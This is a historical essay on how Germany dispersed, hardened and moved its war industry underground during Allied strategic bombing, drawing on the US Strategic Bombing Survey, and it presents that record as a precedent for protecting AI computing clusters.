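# Underground and dispersed war industry as a precedent for protecting AI computing

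## Why factories were buried or scattered, and why the question returns for AI

In the mid-twentieth century, several states tried to protect their arms factories from enemy aircraft. Between 1943 and 1945, while under attack, Germany moved production into mines and tunnels and split it among small sites. Sweden cut plants into rock before any attack came. In 1964, China began building defence and heavy industry in its mountainous interior because its leaders expected a war. One danger all three faced was strategic bombing, air attack on an enemy's industry, transport and cities rather than on its forces in the field.

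Much of what historians know about the German case comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey), the official American study of 1944–47 of what bombing did to Germany and Japan. The place to start is the Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The usual reprint is Air University Press's *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987).

### Four ways to protect a plant

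Dispersal means splitting one plant's production among many smaller sites so that no single attack stops it. The German aircraft industry is the standard example. Its plants were already spread across the country, but manufacturers had done little to split up individual plants before the raids of 1943. The Fighter Staff (Jägerstab), the emergency body that ran fighter production from early 1944, then divided the work among small units. The Survey judged these units "comparatively immune from attack" in its summary (Air University Press edition). But parts that had moved within one factory now had to travel by road or rail, so dispersal worsened the disruption when the Allies later attacked the railways.

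A state can also keep a plant in one piece and harden it, which means building or burying it so that it withstands direct attack. The German navy kept its submarines in pens with concrete roofs twelve feet thick. The bases and pens were a chief target for American bombers in the winter of 1942–43, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that bombs did not penetrate the roofs. An underground plant, meaning a factory in a mine, a tunnel or a purpose-cut rock chamber, takes hardening further. However, the rock does not protect the power line and railway siding outside, and digging is slow. When the Allies attacked the German oil industry in 1944, the German government put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of its recovery. He used as many as 350,000 men on repairs, dispersal and new underground works, but the dispersal and underground works were still unfinished when the war ended.

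Relocation moves production to a region the enemy is less able to reach. After isolated raids in 1941 and 1942, Germany shifted some aircraft production to its eastern territory, although this moved it closer to the Soviet army. Relocation doesn't require concrete shelters, but it protects factories only until the enemy's range increases. In late February 1944 and the weeks that followed, American bombers with long-range fighter escorts hit every known aircraft plant in Germany.

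The cheapest option on paper is concealment, which means keeping the enemy from learning where a plant is or what it does. A plant that depends on secrecy alone has little protection left once the enemy finds it. Leuna, the largest of the German synthetic oil plants, had a highly effective smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. It is only a partial example of concealment, because the smoke hid the aiming point but the Allies knew where the plant was. They attacked it 22 times, with 6,552 bomber sorties (single flights by single aircraft).

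Planners mixed these methods. A tunnel is hard to hit and hard to see from the air, and a workshop under trees is both small and hidden. Their options depended a good deal on the industry, and whether a plant's work can be split up matters at least as much as the thickness of its roof. Aircraft production could be divided into sub-assemblies that small shops could make. A synthetic oil plant was a vast, complex structure, and the Survey's staff concluded that it could not easily be broken up.

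### The bombing of Germany

At Casablanca in January 1943, British and American leaders agreed that their joint air campaign should wreck Germany's military, industrial and economic system and undermine the morale of its people. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, the Allied chiefs of staff approved a detailed plan on 18 May, and a directive of 10 June formally opened the Combined Bomber Offensive. The British had tried daylight raids on industrial targets in 1940 but suffered losses they could not sustain. They then tried to find such targets at night and mostly failed, so they turned to bombing whole cities by night. The Americans flew by day and aimed at particular plants, giving first priority to the aircraft industry, with ball bearings as a companion target. Their bombing was inaccurate by modern standards. The United States Strategic Bombing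 Survey found that, over the whole war, only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

American bombers could not keep up daylight raids deep into Germany without escorts. On 14 October 1943 the Americans sent 228 bombers to the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt and lost 62, and for some months afterwards they largely stopped such raids. The P-51 Mustang, a fighter with enough range to accompany the bombers, changed this. It arrived in December and was available in large numbers by early 1944. In the last week of February the bombers dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft plants while the escorts, under new orders, went looking for German fighters. By spring the German air force could no longer oppose them effectively. The bombers then turned to the French railways ahead of the invasion, to German oil from May and, on a far heavier scale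 from September, to the German railways and canals. Phillip Meilinger, a retired US Air Force pilot and historian, notes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (2011) that 85.9 per cent of all the bombs the American army air forces dropped on Germany fell after D-Day, 6 June 1944. German managers who scattered their plants that spring therefore took on the burden of dispersal before the worst of the bombing had begun, and any assessment of whether it was worthwhile has to allow for that.

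### The Survey as a source

Meilinger credits the idea for the Survey to two airmen, Major General Muir Fairchild, who had taught the doctrine of precision attack on industry before the war, and General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American bombers in Europe. Both took it to General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces. According to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey*, Arnold authorised a forerunner in April 1944, President Roosevelt issued a directive on 9 September, and the War Department established the Survey on 3 November. It was to have 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men, though Meilinger puts the eventual staff at nearly 1,600.

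Civilians ran the US Strategic Bombing Survey, and Arnold wanted them to be ignorant of air power. The chairman, Franklin D'Olier, was president of the Prudential insurance company. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the lawyer George Ball and the financier Paul Nitze served under him. According to Rebecca Grant, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008), the recruiter told Nitze that he was looking for people who knew nothing about the subject.

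The teams followed close behind the advancing armies because records vanished quickly. Four staff members died doing this. At each factory the teams rounded up the production managers, took photographs and went through the accounts. German war records turned up in barns and caves, once in a hen house and twice in coffins. Nitze, Galbraith, Ball and others spent ten days questioning Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who gave them the key and combination to a safe in Munich that held his reports to Hitler.

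The United States Strategic Bombing Survey produced 212 reports on Europe, according to *Holocaust-Era Assets*, a National Archives guide to its holdings. The titles listed in the Truman Library's *Records of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey* range from studies of entire industries, such as oil and ball bearings, to studies of a single aircraft works at Augsburg and the concrete shelter for assembling submarines at Farge. One report on Japan covers only underground aircraft production. The reports on single plants are more useful than the famous summary for learning what protection did for a particular plant.

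The survey reports have gaps. The teams could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory, and Germany had moved part of its aircraft production east. The summary mentions the forced recruitment of foreign workers but not the concentration-camp prisoners who dug and worked in German tunnels, so it cannot be used to judge how many people died because production moved underground. Meilinger adds that the civilian specialists came from management rather than labour, which may have influenced their findings on productivity and morale.

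Speer and the industrialists were describing their own performance to officials of a victorious power, and they had good reason to present themselves as competent. They gave the Survey's staff conflicting accounts on some points, including whether the Fighter Staff had raised output by skimping on quality and spare parts. The staff also never worked out what happened to many of the fighters that the German air force accepted in 1944. Only a minority appeared in combat. The rest may have burned on airfields or stood idle for lack of fuel or pilots, or some may be "an inflation of German production figures", as the Air University Press edition puts it. Every estimate of the cost of dispersal starts from those figures, so the estimates are uncertain too.

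Historians have argued most about whether the people who wrote the Survey had a stake in the reputation of air power. The case that they did is in Gentile (2000), in *Investigating Oneself*, and in the book that Gian Gentile, then a serving army officer, published the year after. The airmen wanted an air force independent of the army, and Arnold expected the Survey to be the basis for later policy on air power. A committee of eminent historians that he set up in 1943 had disappointed him by concluding that bombing could not knock Germany out of the war by early 1944. To staff the Survey, the Army Air Forces chose industrialists, economists and technical experts instead. In Gentile's account, air officers had fixed the organisation and the questions before the civilians started work, so that an unbiased report "was never really a possibility".

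Meilinger (2001), reviewing Gentile's book *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, is not convinced by the charge. He finds it hard to imagine anyone bullying Galbraith, Nitze and Ball into distorting their results, and he quotes D'Olier's statement that nobody had shown the slightest inclination to interfere. He also points out that virtually no one has contested the findings themselves, but his explanation, that no one has the time or resources to go through the data again, weakens this defence. In American Heritage's *Bombs Away*, Galbraith recalled that the Air Force regarded the findings as deeply hostile to its mission and that they came out only after acrimonious discussion, which fits badly with the idea of a report written to order.

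Gentile's argument is persuasive about the questions the Survey asked, but much less so about the records it collected. The Survey concluded that camouflage, smoke, dispersal and underground factories had all helped in some measure, but that none was "really effective" without control of the air. Airmen had good reason to welcome that conclusion, so it should be checked against the records of individual plants. The findings on how quickly bombed factories recovered deserve more credit because they embarrassed the people who had commissioned the study.

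### Why the record matters now

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, on clusters of many thousands of AI chips linked to work on one model together. The chips, along with the power, cooling and networking they need, are known as compute. The largest clusters sit in a few very large sites, which makes compute a concentrated target somewhat like Schweinfurt, where plants in and around the town made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Strategists disagree about whether a state could protect such sites from a determined rival, and one much-debated proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. The strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 have made the question less hypothetical. War factories provide the largest body of evidence on what happens when a state buries or scatters industry that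 an enemy wants to destroy, though how much of that evidence applies to AI is an open question.

That evidence comes in several kinds, which do not all measure the same thing. Estimates for the whole German aircraft industry come first because they show the scale of the burden. Plant inspections and company records then show the problems managers faced at particular sites. The account of the Mittelwerk, the tunnel factory that built the V-2 rocket, needs archives and testimony because production tables do not record the prisoners who died there. Production records from Germany and Japan help explain why plants stopped even when bombs had not hit them. The Swedish evidence is the engineering records of a programme that no enemy ever attacked, and the Chinese evidence is economists' research on the economic cost of moving industry inland. Present-day observations follow, covering data centres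 that have been attacked and others already underground, and the last step is to compare war factories with training clusters.

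## Industry-wide estimates of what dispersal cost German aircraft output

The main estimate of how much aircraft output Germany lost to dispersal comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The Survey's Aircraft Division estimated that bombing reduced German output by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, and attributed about half of that loss to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. The reliability of this estimate depends on how manufacturers moved and on how many aircraft the Division assumed they would have built without the bombing.

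### From separate buildings to a general order

The German Air Ministry, which directed and largely financed the industry's growth after 1933, was preparing for air raids well before the war. With rare exceptions, it limited each factory building to about 75,000 square feet (roughly 7,000 square metres). A new aircraft plant was therefore a group of buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres, usually in open country, and managers normally had each kind of work done in at least two places. Frydag, who later directed the industry's main committee for aircraft, estimated that even this mild form of dispersal made such plants 20 to 25 per cent less efficient in 1936 than one large building would have been.

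Focke-Wulf, the maker of the FW 190 fighter, was the first big firm to leave its home city. British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941 convinced its head, Kurt Tank, to split production among four towns far to the east: Marienburg, Posen, Cottbus and Sorau. Horace Gilbert, in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946), dates the decision to late 1941. Gilbert was a business economist at Caltech who appears to have worked on the Division's report, so his article is useful for detail but not as an independent check on it. On 9 October 1943, less than two years after the decision, American bombers wrecked the plant at Marienburg, in East Prussia, in their longest raid up to that time.

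Few other firms followed Focke-Wulf. In April 1942, after a British attack, the Air Ministry told aircraft companies to move their stocks of materials into neighbouring towns. Its planners finished a study that year of how to disperse the whole industry, but nobody acted on it. The High Command disliked the study's defensive character, and industrialists thought dispersal would be inefficient and costly. Willy Messerschmitt believed until 1943 that his main plants at Augsburg and Regensburg were out of range. *Economics of Nazi Tunnels* (Shepherd 2010), citing Neil Gregor's history of Daimler-Benz, reports that the company, which made aircraft engines, was also very reluctant to disperse until bombs hit its Mannheim plant in April 1943.

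Dispersal became urgent after the second raid on the Schweinfurt ball-bearing plants, in October 1943. The next morning Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, called an emergency meeting in Berlin and demanded to know why nobody had dispersed the bearing plants. Gilbert adds that someone calmed him by reminding him that he had promised the air force would protect the country from such attacks.

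Officials then moved the machine tools to new sites, using a dispersal plan that had sat unused since the previous year. At the same time, they confiscated and rationed the bearings held by manufacturers, distributors and large users, whose stocks turned out to be surprisingly large. They also told designers to remove bearings that an aircraft did not need. Airframe designers removed up to 80 per cent of theirs, but engine designers could remove almost none. Bearing production was nearly back to normal within three months, and aircraft manufacturers never ran critically short. The confiscated stocks were more than enough to meet demand while the plants recovered, so dispersal does not deserve all the credit for this.

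The general order to disperse the aircraft industry came only in late February 1944, after six days in which escorted American bombers attacked 23 airframe plants and three engine plants. The planners of 1942 had expected to move an intact industry, but firms now had to move while repairing bomb damage and while the new Fighter Staff was demanding far more fighters.

### The scale of the move

Karl-Otto Saur, the chief of the Fighter Staff, planned to break up 27 main airframe plants into 729 small ones. That is exactly 27 sites per plant, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a count of suitable buildings. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, firms had occupied about 300 sites by the end of the war, or eleven for each original plant. Gilbert gives 329 and says the firms reached that number in March and April 1944 alone. The dates are a year apart, and it is not clear which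 is right. Engine makers spread 51 plants, some of them the result of earlier moves, over 249 sites between April and August 1944.

Parts suppliers moved too. Bosch, practically the only source of magnetos for German aircraft engines, sent some of its work to Silesia and then to Moravia, and scattered the rest among 70 workshops around Stuttgart. The Division thought that a raid on Bosch before September 1943 might have delayed the aircraft programme by several months.

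Firms had to find their own premises, and many took over textile mills or tram sheds. They ran the new sites as branches rather than subcontracting the work. The authorities ordered each plant's workers, German and foreign, to move with the machines, so the firms did not have to train a new workforce at every site. By October 1944 only 52 per cent of the industry's workers were German. Another 36 per cent were foreigners, many of whom had come under coercion, and 12 per cent were prisoners of war and Jews. An employer who had to persuade people to move would have lost more output than German firms did.

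Before moving a workshop, managers usually ran extra shifts to stockpile parts, which kept final assembly going while the workshop was shut down. Most moves still caused a temporary drop in production.

### How the Survey arrived at 18,000 aircraft

The Aircraft Division worked from the official programmes, which set monthly targets for manufacturers. It joined segments of successive programmes into a single curve of planned output and subtracted actual deliveries. For July 1943 to December 1944, the difference was 18,492 aircraft. Single-engine fighters accounted for 11,662, twin-engine fighters for 2,691 and twin-engine bombers for 1,150. Nearly all the rest were transports, trainers and gliders.

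The industry reported building about 53,000 aircraft in the same eighteen months. If the Division was right, Germany could have built about 71,000, and bombing prevented 25 per cent of that potential output. Half of the loss, about 9,000 aircraft or 13 per cent of potential output, would then be due to dispersal and its after-effects.

These estimates depend on the programmes. The Division believed its curve was realistic, and Frydag volunteered the opinion that the industry could have met the targets if nobody had bombed it. But his committee had advised on the programmes and later took over the planning, so he was partly vouching for his own work. The programmes also changed every few months. Total output peaked at 4,007 aircraft in July 1944, and the shortfall for that month varies greatly with the programme chosen.

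| Date of programme | Aircraft planned for July 1944 | Shortfall in actual output |
|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | 4,937 | 19% |
| August 1943 | 3,850 | None (output was 4% higher) |
| October 1943 | 5,404 | 26% |
| December 1943 | 4,811 | 17% |
| July 1944 | 4,168 | 4% |

The Division itself called the programmes of July, September and December 1944 "fantasy" because they required output to climb far too steeply. The gap between planned and actual output was widest after the summer of 1944, so Germany may never have been able to build some of the 18,000 missing aircraft.

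Some of the shortfall also had causes other than bombing. Planners had high hopes for the Me 262 jet fighter, but Junkers could not get its engine ready for line production until June 1944, and the Division found no direct loss of Me 262s to bomb damage. The Fighter Staff gave fighters priority over everything else, which must have held back some of the missing transports and trainers. However, planners drew up most of these programmes while raids were under way and may have allowed for some disruption, in which case the gap would understate the loss. On balance, the figure of 18,000 looks closer to an upper limit than to a midpoint.

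The even split between direct damage and dispersal has even less support. The US Strategic Bombing Survey described it as the best estimate that could be made but gave no calculation. In another chapter, the Survey wrote that dispersal may well have reduced aircraft output more than direct bombing did.

The records of the engine maker BMW show how hard it is to separate losses caused by bombing from losses caused by dispersal. BMW lost about 400 engines to a raid on its Munich-Allach plant in March 1943 and about 200 to another in December. In June 1944 it began moving the plant's work to a railway tunnel in Alsace. It finished in September, but the Allied armies were approaching, so it spent until November moving back to sites around Munich. Monthly output of its main fighter engine fell from 1,000 in May to 310 in November, and the Division blamed dispersal for the loss of several thousand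 engines. But the Division's own list of raids includes nine American attacks on Allach between June and October, while BMW was moving, so these figures don't show how many engines were lost to each cause.

Dispersal could also speed up recovery. A raid in July 1944 on the Junkers engine plant at Taucha led to the loss of about 800 engines. The Division credited dispersal with returning production to its previous peak by November, and in December output was higher than ever. Because cases differ so much, a range is safer than a single figure for dispersal's share of the 18,000 losses. If that share was between one-third and two-thirds, dispersal reduced output by 8 to 17 per cent of its potential.

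These are gross costs. The Division also judged that without dispersal Germany would probably have suffered "an equal or even larger production loss". On that judgement, an industry that had not dispersed would have lost at least 18,000 aircraft to direct damage, compared with about 9,000 for the dispersed industry, so dispersal saved at least as many aircraft as it cost. The Division did not calculate this saving either, and it depends on what the Allies would have done. From June 1944 they never ranked the aircraft industry higher than third among their strategic targets, and over the whole war it received only about 4 per cent of their bombs. If they had returned to large, intact plants with the force available by the autumn of 1944, the losses could have been very heavy, but if they had concentrated on oil and railways anyway, many of the firms that moved would have been better off staying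 where they were.

### What firms gave up by scattering

Supervisors were the hardest people to find. A firm that had run one large plant now needed competent managers at ten or more small ones, while the army was taking men from all of them. Gilbert thought machines, tools and ordinary workers were not too difficult to disperse, but that thinning out the supervisors had created an impossible situation. Inspection also suffered, because the Air Ministry's inspectors had several times as many sites to cover. They deputised the companies' own inspectors, and kept doing so after Saur ordered them to stop because they lacked the staff to do the work themselves.

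Dispersed plants also needed more indirect workers, who did not build the aircraft themselves. Frydag estimated that dispersal required about 20 per cent more workers, including those who transported parts, checked them and chased late deliveries. He separately estimated that indirect workers had grown from a little over 40 per cent of the workforce to more than 50 per cent. The two estimates are consistent, because if 60 production workers once needed 40 others to support them and now needed 60, a workforce of 100 had become one of 120. Employment figures for October 1944 put the indirect share higher still, at 57 per cent of the staff at the airframe firms' own plants.

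Dispersal shortened production runs. A small workshop makes fewer copies of each part, so it spreads setup time over less output, and its workers get less practice. Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement until 1944, thought this explained much of the industry's low efficiency.

Tooling was a bottleneck throughout. Workers assemble an airframe in jigs, heavy steel frames that hold the parts in exact position. Every new site needed its own set, and every set had to match a master jig, which firms sent from plant to plant for checking. Even before the general order, Tank said that Allied attacks had forced Focke-Wulf to spend about three million man-hours on jigs and other tooling. Hundreds of new branches then needed tools at the same time. Officials tried and failed to get toolmakers back from the armed forces. The US Strategic Bombing Survey considered this shortage one reason production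 fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944.

A change to an aircraft's design now had to reach every site that made the part. The Division thought it practically impossible to make such changes efficiently across so many sites, though firms eased the problem by having each plant concentrate on one version of a fighter. Each site also needed its own stock of materials, which tied up metal that a single large plant could have used, and all the sites depended on the railways to bring their parts together. The manufacturer Ernst Heinkel was convinced that Saur had taken dispersal much too far.

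Junkers estimated that moving also cost it about 50 million Reichsmarks. That was about fourteen weeks' basic pay for its 49,000 workers, at the ordinary wage of one mark an hour and 72 hours a week. The company lost three months of engine production when it moved engine work into the tunnels at Nordhausen.

These items are hard to add up because most are estimates by men explaining why they had missed their targets. Output per worker is a useful check. In the summer of 1943 the industry produced about 1.5 pounds of airframe per worker per day. By July 1944 the figure was 1.4 pounds, although the working week had risen from 50–60 hours to 72, so output per hour had fallen by more than output per day. Bomb damage and inexperienced workers account for some of that fall, but it is about what one would expect if Frydag's estimate was roughly right.

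### Why production rose anyway

German aircraft output rose 56 per cent, from 25,527 in 1943 to 39,807 in 1944, the year of the heaviest raids and the general dispersal. It could rise mainly because the industry had been using only part of its capacity. Around the start of the war, its plants built about 700 aircraft a month on a single 40-hour weekly shift. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that they had at least twice the plant and equipment they needed. In theory, the Allies could have destroyed half of it, and the other half could have made up the loss by working two shifts. The Survey thought that the factories of 1941, if left alone, could probably have matched German output in the best months of 1944.

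The timing also helped the Fighter Staff. In August and October 1943, months before it existed, the Air Ministry had sharply raised its targets, and firms had ordered materials and started making parts to match. The raids of late 1943 mostly hit final assembly, so unfinished aircraft and parts piled up at earlier stages. The Fighter Staff worked through this backlog in the spring. By March 1944 production was rising at the rate planned in October, about two months late. Saur also moved effort from the early stages of production to the late ones, which raised the current monthly totals but reduced later ones. The Division suspected that this explained much of his success in March and April.

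Pressure accounted for the rest. Plants worked seven days a week from March to September. Workers on the 72-hour week received extra food, including three times the previous meat ration, and couriers rushed scarce materials to where they were needed. Saur's staff threatened to send managers to the Dachau concentration camp if they missed their schedules.

The shift to smaller aircraft explains little of the surge in German output in the first half of 1944. From February to July the number of aircraft rose by 109 per cent and their total airframe weight by 98 per cent. The Survey's summary of the aircraft evidence nevertheless cited the shift as a reason to play down the increase in output.

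So the increase does not prove that dispersal did little harm to production. Firms made up for the disruption by using spare capacity and working longer hours, which they could do only once. An industry already running its machines around the clock would have lost output from the first day of the move.

### How far the Allies misjudged production

Allied intelligence officers estimated German production for 1944 at 22,440 aircraft, but the air force received 39,807. In 1941 their estimate had been nearly twice actual output, and in the second half of 1943 it was only 3 per cent too low. The serious error came in the first half of 1944, when they estimated 1,870 aircraft a month and the real figure was 2,811. Almost all of that error was in single-engine fighters, which they put at 655 a month instead of 1,581. The estimate for the whole year is exactly twelve times their monthly figure for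 the first half, so it looks like a projection rather than a separate count.

Dispersal made the industry harder to follow, but it cannot fully explain why the estimates were wrong. Analysts could seldom identify more than the main outlines of the networks that firms had created, and they did not know where many important sites were. However, the general dispersal order came in late February, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey considered target intelligence reasonably good for another month or two. The estimates were already badly wrong by then.

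A more basic problem was that analysts judged production from photographs of roofs. Survey teams who later visited the airframe plants rated over 60 per cent of the wartime estimates of equipment damage as poor. Bombs had wrecked the buildings but left many machines usable, and firms could dig these out and restart them fairly quickly. Analysts also used unreliable sources and tended to overestimate the raids' effects.

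The error gave the factories some protection. The Jockey Committee, the Anglo-American group that drew up the weekly list of aircraft targets, relied largely on these damage assessments when it decided to take a plant off the list. A factory that looked out of action from the air could therefore resume production without being raided again. Gilbert wondered whether the Allies would have invaded France on schedule if they had known how many fighters Germany was building.

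### Later historians and the limits of the estimate

Economic historians have since disagreed about why German arms production grew, and their answers affect the estimate. Gilbert blamed the idle capacity of the early war years on the arrogance of leaders who expected to win without an all-out effort. Richard Overy, as Shepherd summarises him, instead argues that rearmament was well under way before 1942 and that Hitler had hoped for several more years to build up German industry after taking Poland, but Britain and France intervened too early. On this view, factories could have been half-used in 1940 because the war began before an investment programme was complete.

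Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), likewise traces much of the later growth in arms output to investment made earlier in the war. Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb, in their work on Speer's supposed armaments miracle, stress learning and the growing use of outside suppliers. Firms needed fewer hours for each aircraft as they built more of them, and a firm that disperses its people along with its machines keeps most of what they have learned. The Aircraft Division had similarly noticed that German firms' experience in tooling and production engineering carried on without interruption when they split up their operations in 1943 and 1944. But if practice reduced the hours needed for each aircraft, splitting production into short runs would have slowed further gains. Subtracting actual from planned output cannot separate these two effects or show how much a less experienced firm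 would have lost.

Aircraft counts also leave out quality. Gallant (2018), a Marine Corps officer, argues in *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance during German Aviation Manufacturing* that dispersal worsened the shortage of skilled workers and so contributed to irregular production and declining standards. He draws on Daniel Uziel's history of the industry, which follows its shift from skilled craftsmen to mass production and forced labour. His claim that Germany was left with a fleet of unusable aircraft by 1945 goes too far. He cites a study of one Heinkel works in occupied Poland, which used forced labour and never produced a flyable aircraft. The Division found no conclusive evidence that production faults had reduced performance by more than 5 to 10 per cent, and early results from tests in England in 1945 suggested that quality had held up to the end. The Division accepted that parts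 from different sites did not always fit, and Göring complained that even landing wheels sometimes failed to match.

The estimate counts only aircraft that were never built, so it also leaves out costs that fell on other budgets. Speer's ministry and the Todt Organisation, the state's construction arm, carried out major repairs without charging the aircraft firms, and the government paid for the move underground. This work used labour, steel and cement that could have served other parts of the war effort.

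Building 9,000 more aircraft would not have put 9,000 more into combat either, since most of the fighters that the air force accepted in 1944 never appeared there. Frydag told the US Strategic Bombing Survey that he had repeatedly asked why the industry was working so hard when the number of aircraft in operation seemed to stay the same.

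## Inspections and company records of German underground and forest plants

According to Gilbert, German managers were demanding space underground within a few months of the general dispersal order, so they could bring their scattered operations back together. After the war, Allied teams inspected some of the mines, tunnels and forest workshops that firms had moved into, and some companies supplied figures on cost and construction time.

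### Why firms moved underground

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, in the summary of its aircraft report, attributed the move underground to the breakdown of transport between scattered plants, which forced planners to concentrate production again. The dates in the same report don't quite fit this account. The government set up an agency to find and prepare underground sites when it ordered dispersal, and Daimler-Benz was ordered to move into a mine that spring, months before the heaviest raids on the German railways. Gilbert could not tell whether officials had seen dispersal as permanent or as a stopgap until the underground plants were ready. The transport crisis strengthened the case for going underground, but the programme was already well under way.

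The rocket programme had moved underground first, after British bombers attacked its research station at Peenemünde in August 1943. Jet engines followed, then engines for conventional fighters, and then the fighters themselves. Industrialists had regarded mines and tunnels as poor places to manufacture anything, but they changed their minds because they were losing so many working hours to air-raid alerts, whether or not any bombs fell on the plant. Shepherd quotes Speer's memoirs to show that he still did not believe concrete could defeat bombers and would have preferred to spend the resources on fighters.

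Officials looked at mine galleries, railway tunnels, salt mines and old fortifications. In 1944 Speer's ministry and the SS, which ran the concentration camps, searched separately and so secretively that both sometimes inspected the same site without knowing about the other's visit. In August Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, learned of large catacombs under Warsaw and was so impressed that he ordered his chief of administration to look for similar spaces in Prague, Breslau and elsewhere.

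The SS also had prisoners to do the digging. *Zwangsarbeit von KZ-Häftlingen in der Rüstungsindustrie* (Brückler 2017) explains that the Fighter Staff put the 20 largest underground projects under an SS special staff led by Hans Kammler. Kammler's "A" projects mostly enlarged existing spaces, while his "B" projects were larger new excavations.

The most detailed records of how this worked at a single location come from Porta Westfalica, in the sandstone hills near Minden. *Nazi Tunnels*, a dissertation by Shepherd (2016), examines these records, and its technical chapter, *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*, also describes how officials chose the firms. Industry committees proposed several factories, and an office in Speer's ministry picked the one whose move it expected to do most to relieve a production bottleneck, even if another factory was more important to the war.

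At Porta the Air Ministry spent 480,000 Reichsmarks (RM) to turn an old ore-exploration tunnel into a workshop. Moving the bearing maker Böhme into a former quarry cost only RM 23,500, and the firm paid RM 7,200 a month in rent for about 43,000 square feet. Because the state paid for the conversion, firms had little financial reason to refuse even an unsuitable site.

### Mines, tunnels and quarries as workplaces

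Few of the sites offered good working conditions. Workers and materials reached some of them through vertical shafts, so the whole plant could work only as fast as the lift could supply it. Others had level entrances, but the danger of a cave-in usually kept the working spaces narrow. Builders seldom lined the interiors with concrete, and the bare rock gave off dust, let in water and sometimes fell on people and machines. Most sites were also far from any supply of labour, so the authorities had to build barracks nearby and bring workers in.

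Salt mines were a common choice, especially in southern Lower Saxony, as Krassmann notes in *Untertageverlagerungen der deutschen Rüstungsindustrie im südlichen Niedersachsen*. The Survey's aircraft report describes two with very different results. In one, Büssing, which made aircraft engines under licence from Daimler-Benz, moved part of its work into a poorly ventilated mine, where the air became so humid that its precision machine tools corroded badly. The larger machines did not fit in the shaft, so workers took them apart and damaged some on the way down.

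Junkers had far less trouble at Tarthun, near Magdeburg. Its plant occupied about 200,000 square feet of a salt mine, where some 2,400 workers built sections of the Ju 88, FW 190 and He 162 and did some final assembly. The pure salt walls absorbed moisture from the air, the ventilation was adequate, and the managers had no complaint about the space. Their main difficulty was the lift to the workings, 1,600 feet down, which carried so few people at a time that workers had to travel up and down continually to change shifts. The US Strategic Bombing Survey was certain that this reduced efficiency but did not estimate by how much.

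Both sites were salt mines, so the rock alone does not explain the difference. Ventilation and the type of work mattered. Slight corrosion ruins a tool for cutting engine parts to fine tolerances, but damp is less of a problem for riveting a fuselage. Tarthun also casts doubt on Gilbert's statement that assembling aircraft underground was impractical, since it could be done with small aircraft and a large enough mine.

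Good engineering could make up for an unpromising site. One of the quarries at Porta was a hall nearly 100 yards long and more than 55 feet high. Builders fitted four factory floors into it and closed the mouth with a concrete wall four feet thick. A fan drew in outside air, which passed through a water spray for cleaning and cooling in hot weather and over heaters in cold weather. The engineers aimed for 58 to 65 per cent humidity and eight complete air changes an hour. Böhme assembled bearings there from September 1944 until early April 1945. However, the plant still relied on boilers outside on the hillside, water from the town, and steel balls from Schweinfurt and other places.

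The radio valve factory across the river was well equipped but fell far short of its target. The Germans had moved its machinery from the Eindhoven works of Philips, the Dutch electrical firm, into a second quarry with more than 86,000 square feet of floor on nine levels. The lighting was excellent, and the tool room was in very good order. The plant was supposed to make 12,000 valves a day, but it produced only about 7,000 working valves in total during the last months of the war. Dust had got into many of the rest, and the workers, mostly young Jewish women from concentration camps, had sabotaged others.

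### The Goldfisch plant

The Survey's fullest account of an underground factory concerns Goldfisch, the Daimler-Benz works in a gypsum mine at Neckarelz, near Heidelberg. In the spring of 1944 the company received orders to move part of its engine production there from Genshagen, south of Berlin. Planners wanted to make crankshafts, cylinder heads and connecting rods in the mine and send them by rail to Genshagen for assembly into engines. About 500,000 square feet of the mine was usable, and the plan was for 7,000 workers and 2,500 machine tools.

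The entrance was about 100 feet up a hillside, and only a primitive road led to it. The SS organisation in charge of preparing the site had to level the floors and install ventilation, electricity and sanitation. It also had to bring the railway closer, because the nearest place to unload wagons was at Neckarelz. Builders later laid a branch line to a point halfway up the slope, from which a lift would carry goods to the mine, but they did not finish the lift until the beginning of 1945. One entrance was too small for the flow of people and materials, so they had to open a second.

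Much of the rest was never finished. The planned underground generating plant was not built, and the works drew its power from the local network. The pumping station on the river Neckar, the storage sheds and the barracks remained incomplete, and the underground kitchen could not serve hot meals until January 1945.

Production started anyway, and the power failed whenever bombs damaged the local generating stations. Damp harmed the machine tools and made the air unbearable for long periods. Managers brought in unheated outside air to get rid of the damp, often by leaving the tunnel entrances open, and many workers fell ill in the draughts. Loose rock fell from the roof of one tunnel, killing people and damaging machines. Workers could hardly machine engine parts precisely under these conditions.

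Air attacks on transport finally stopped the plant, although the mine protected its machines. During the winter, the attacks interrupted deliveries of materials and made it difficult to work with Genshagen. In the spring, low-flying aircraft attacked local roads and railways until work became impossible. On 23 March 1945 heavy bombers attacked the railway bridge near the mine and damaged the power cables, the water main, the access road and the railway. Without power, water or transport, nobody could use the machines. Several bombs also fell on the hill directly above the workings, but they dislodged only a few rocks and did no serious damage.

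Daimler-Benz's managers concluded that even an underground plant needs its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line, as well as underground transport for workers and materials. They told the US Strategic Bombing Survey that working underground without these was "a hopeless undertaking". They had reasons to stress the site's defects, because the SS had prepared it and the company had been reluctant to disperse. But the damage of 23 March supports their claim about power and water.

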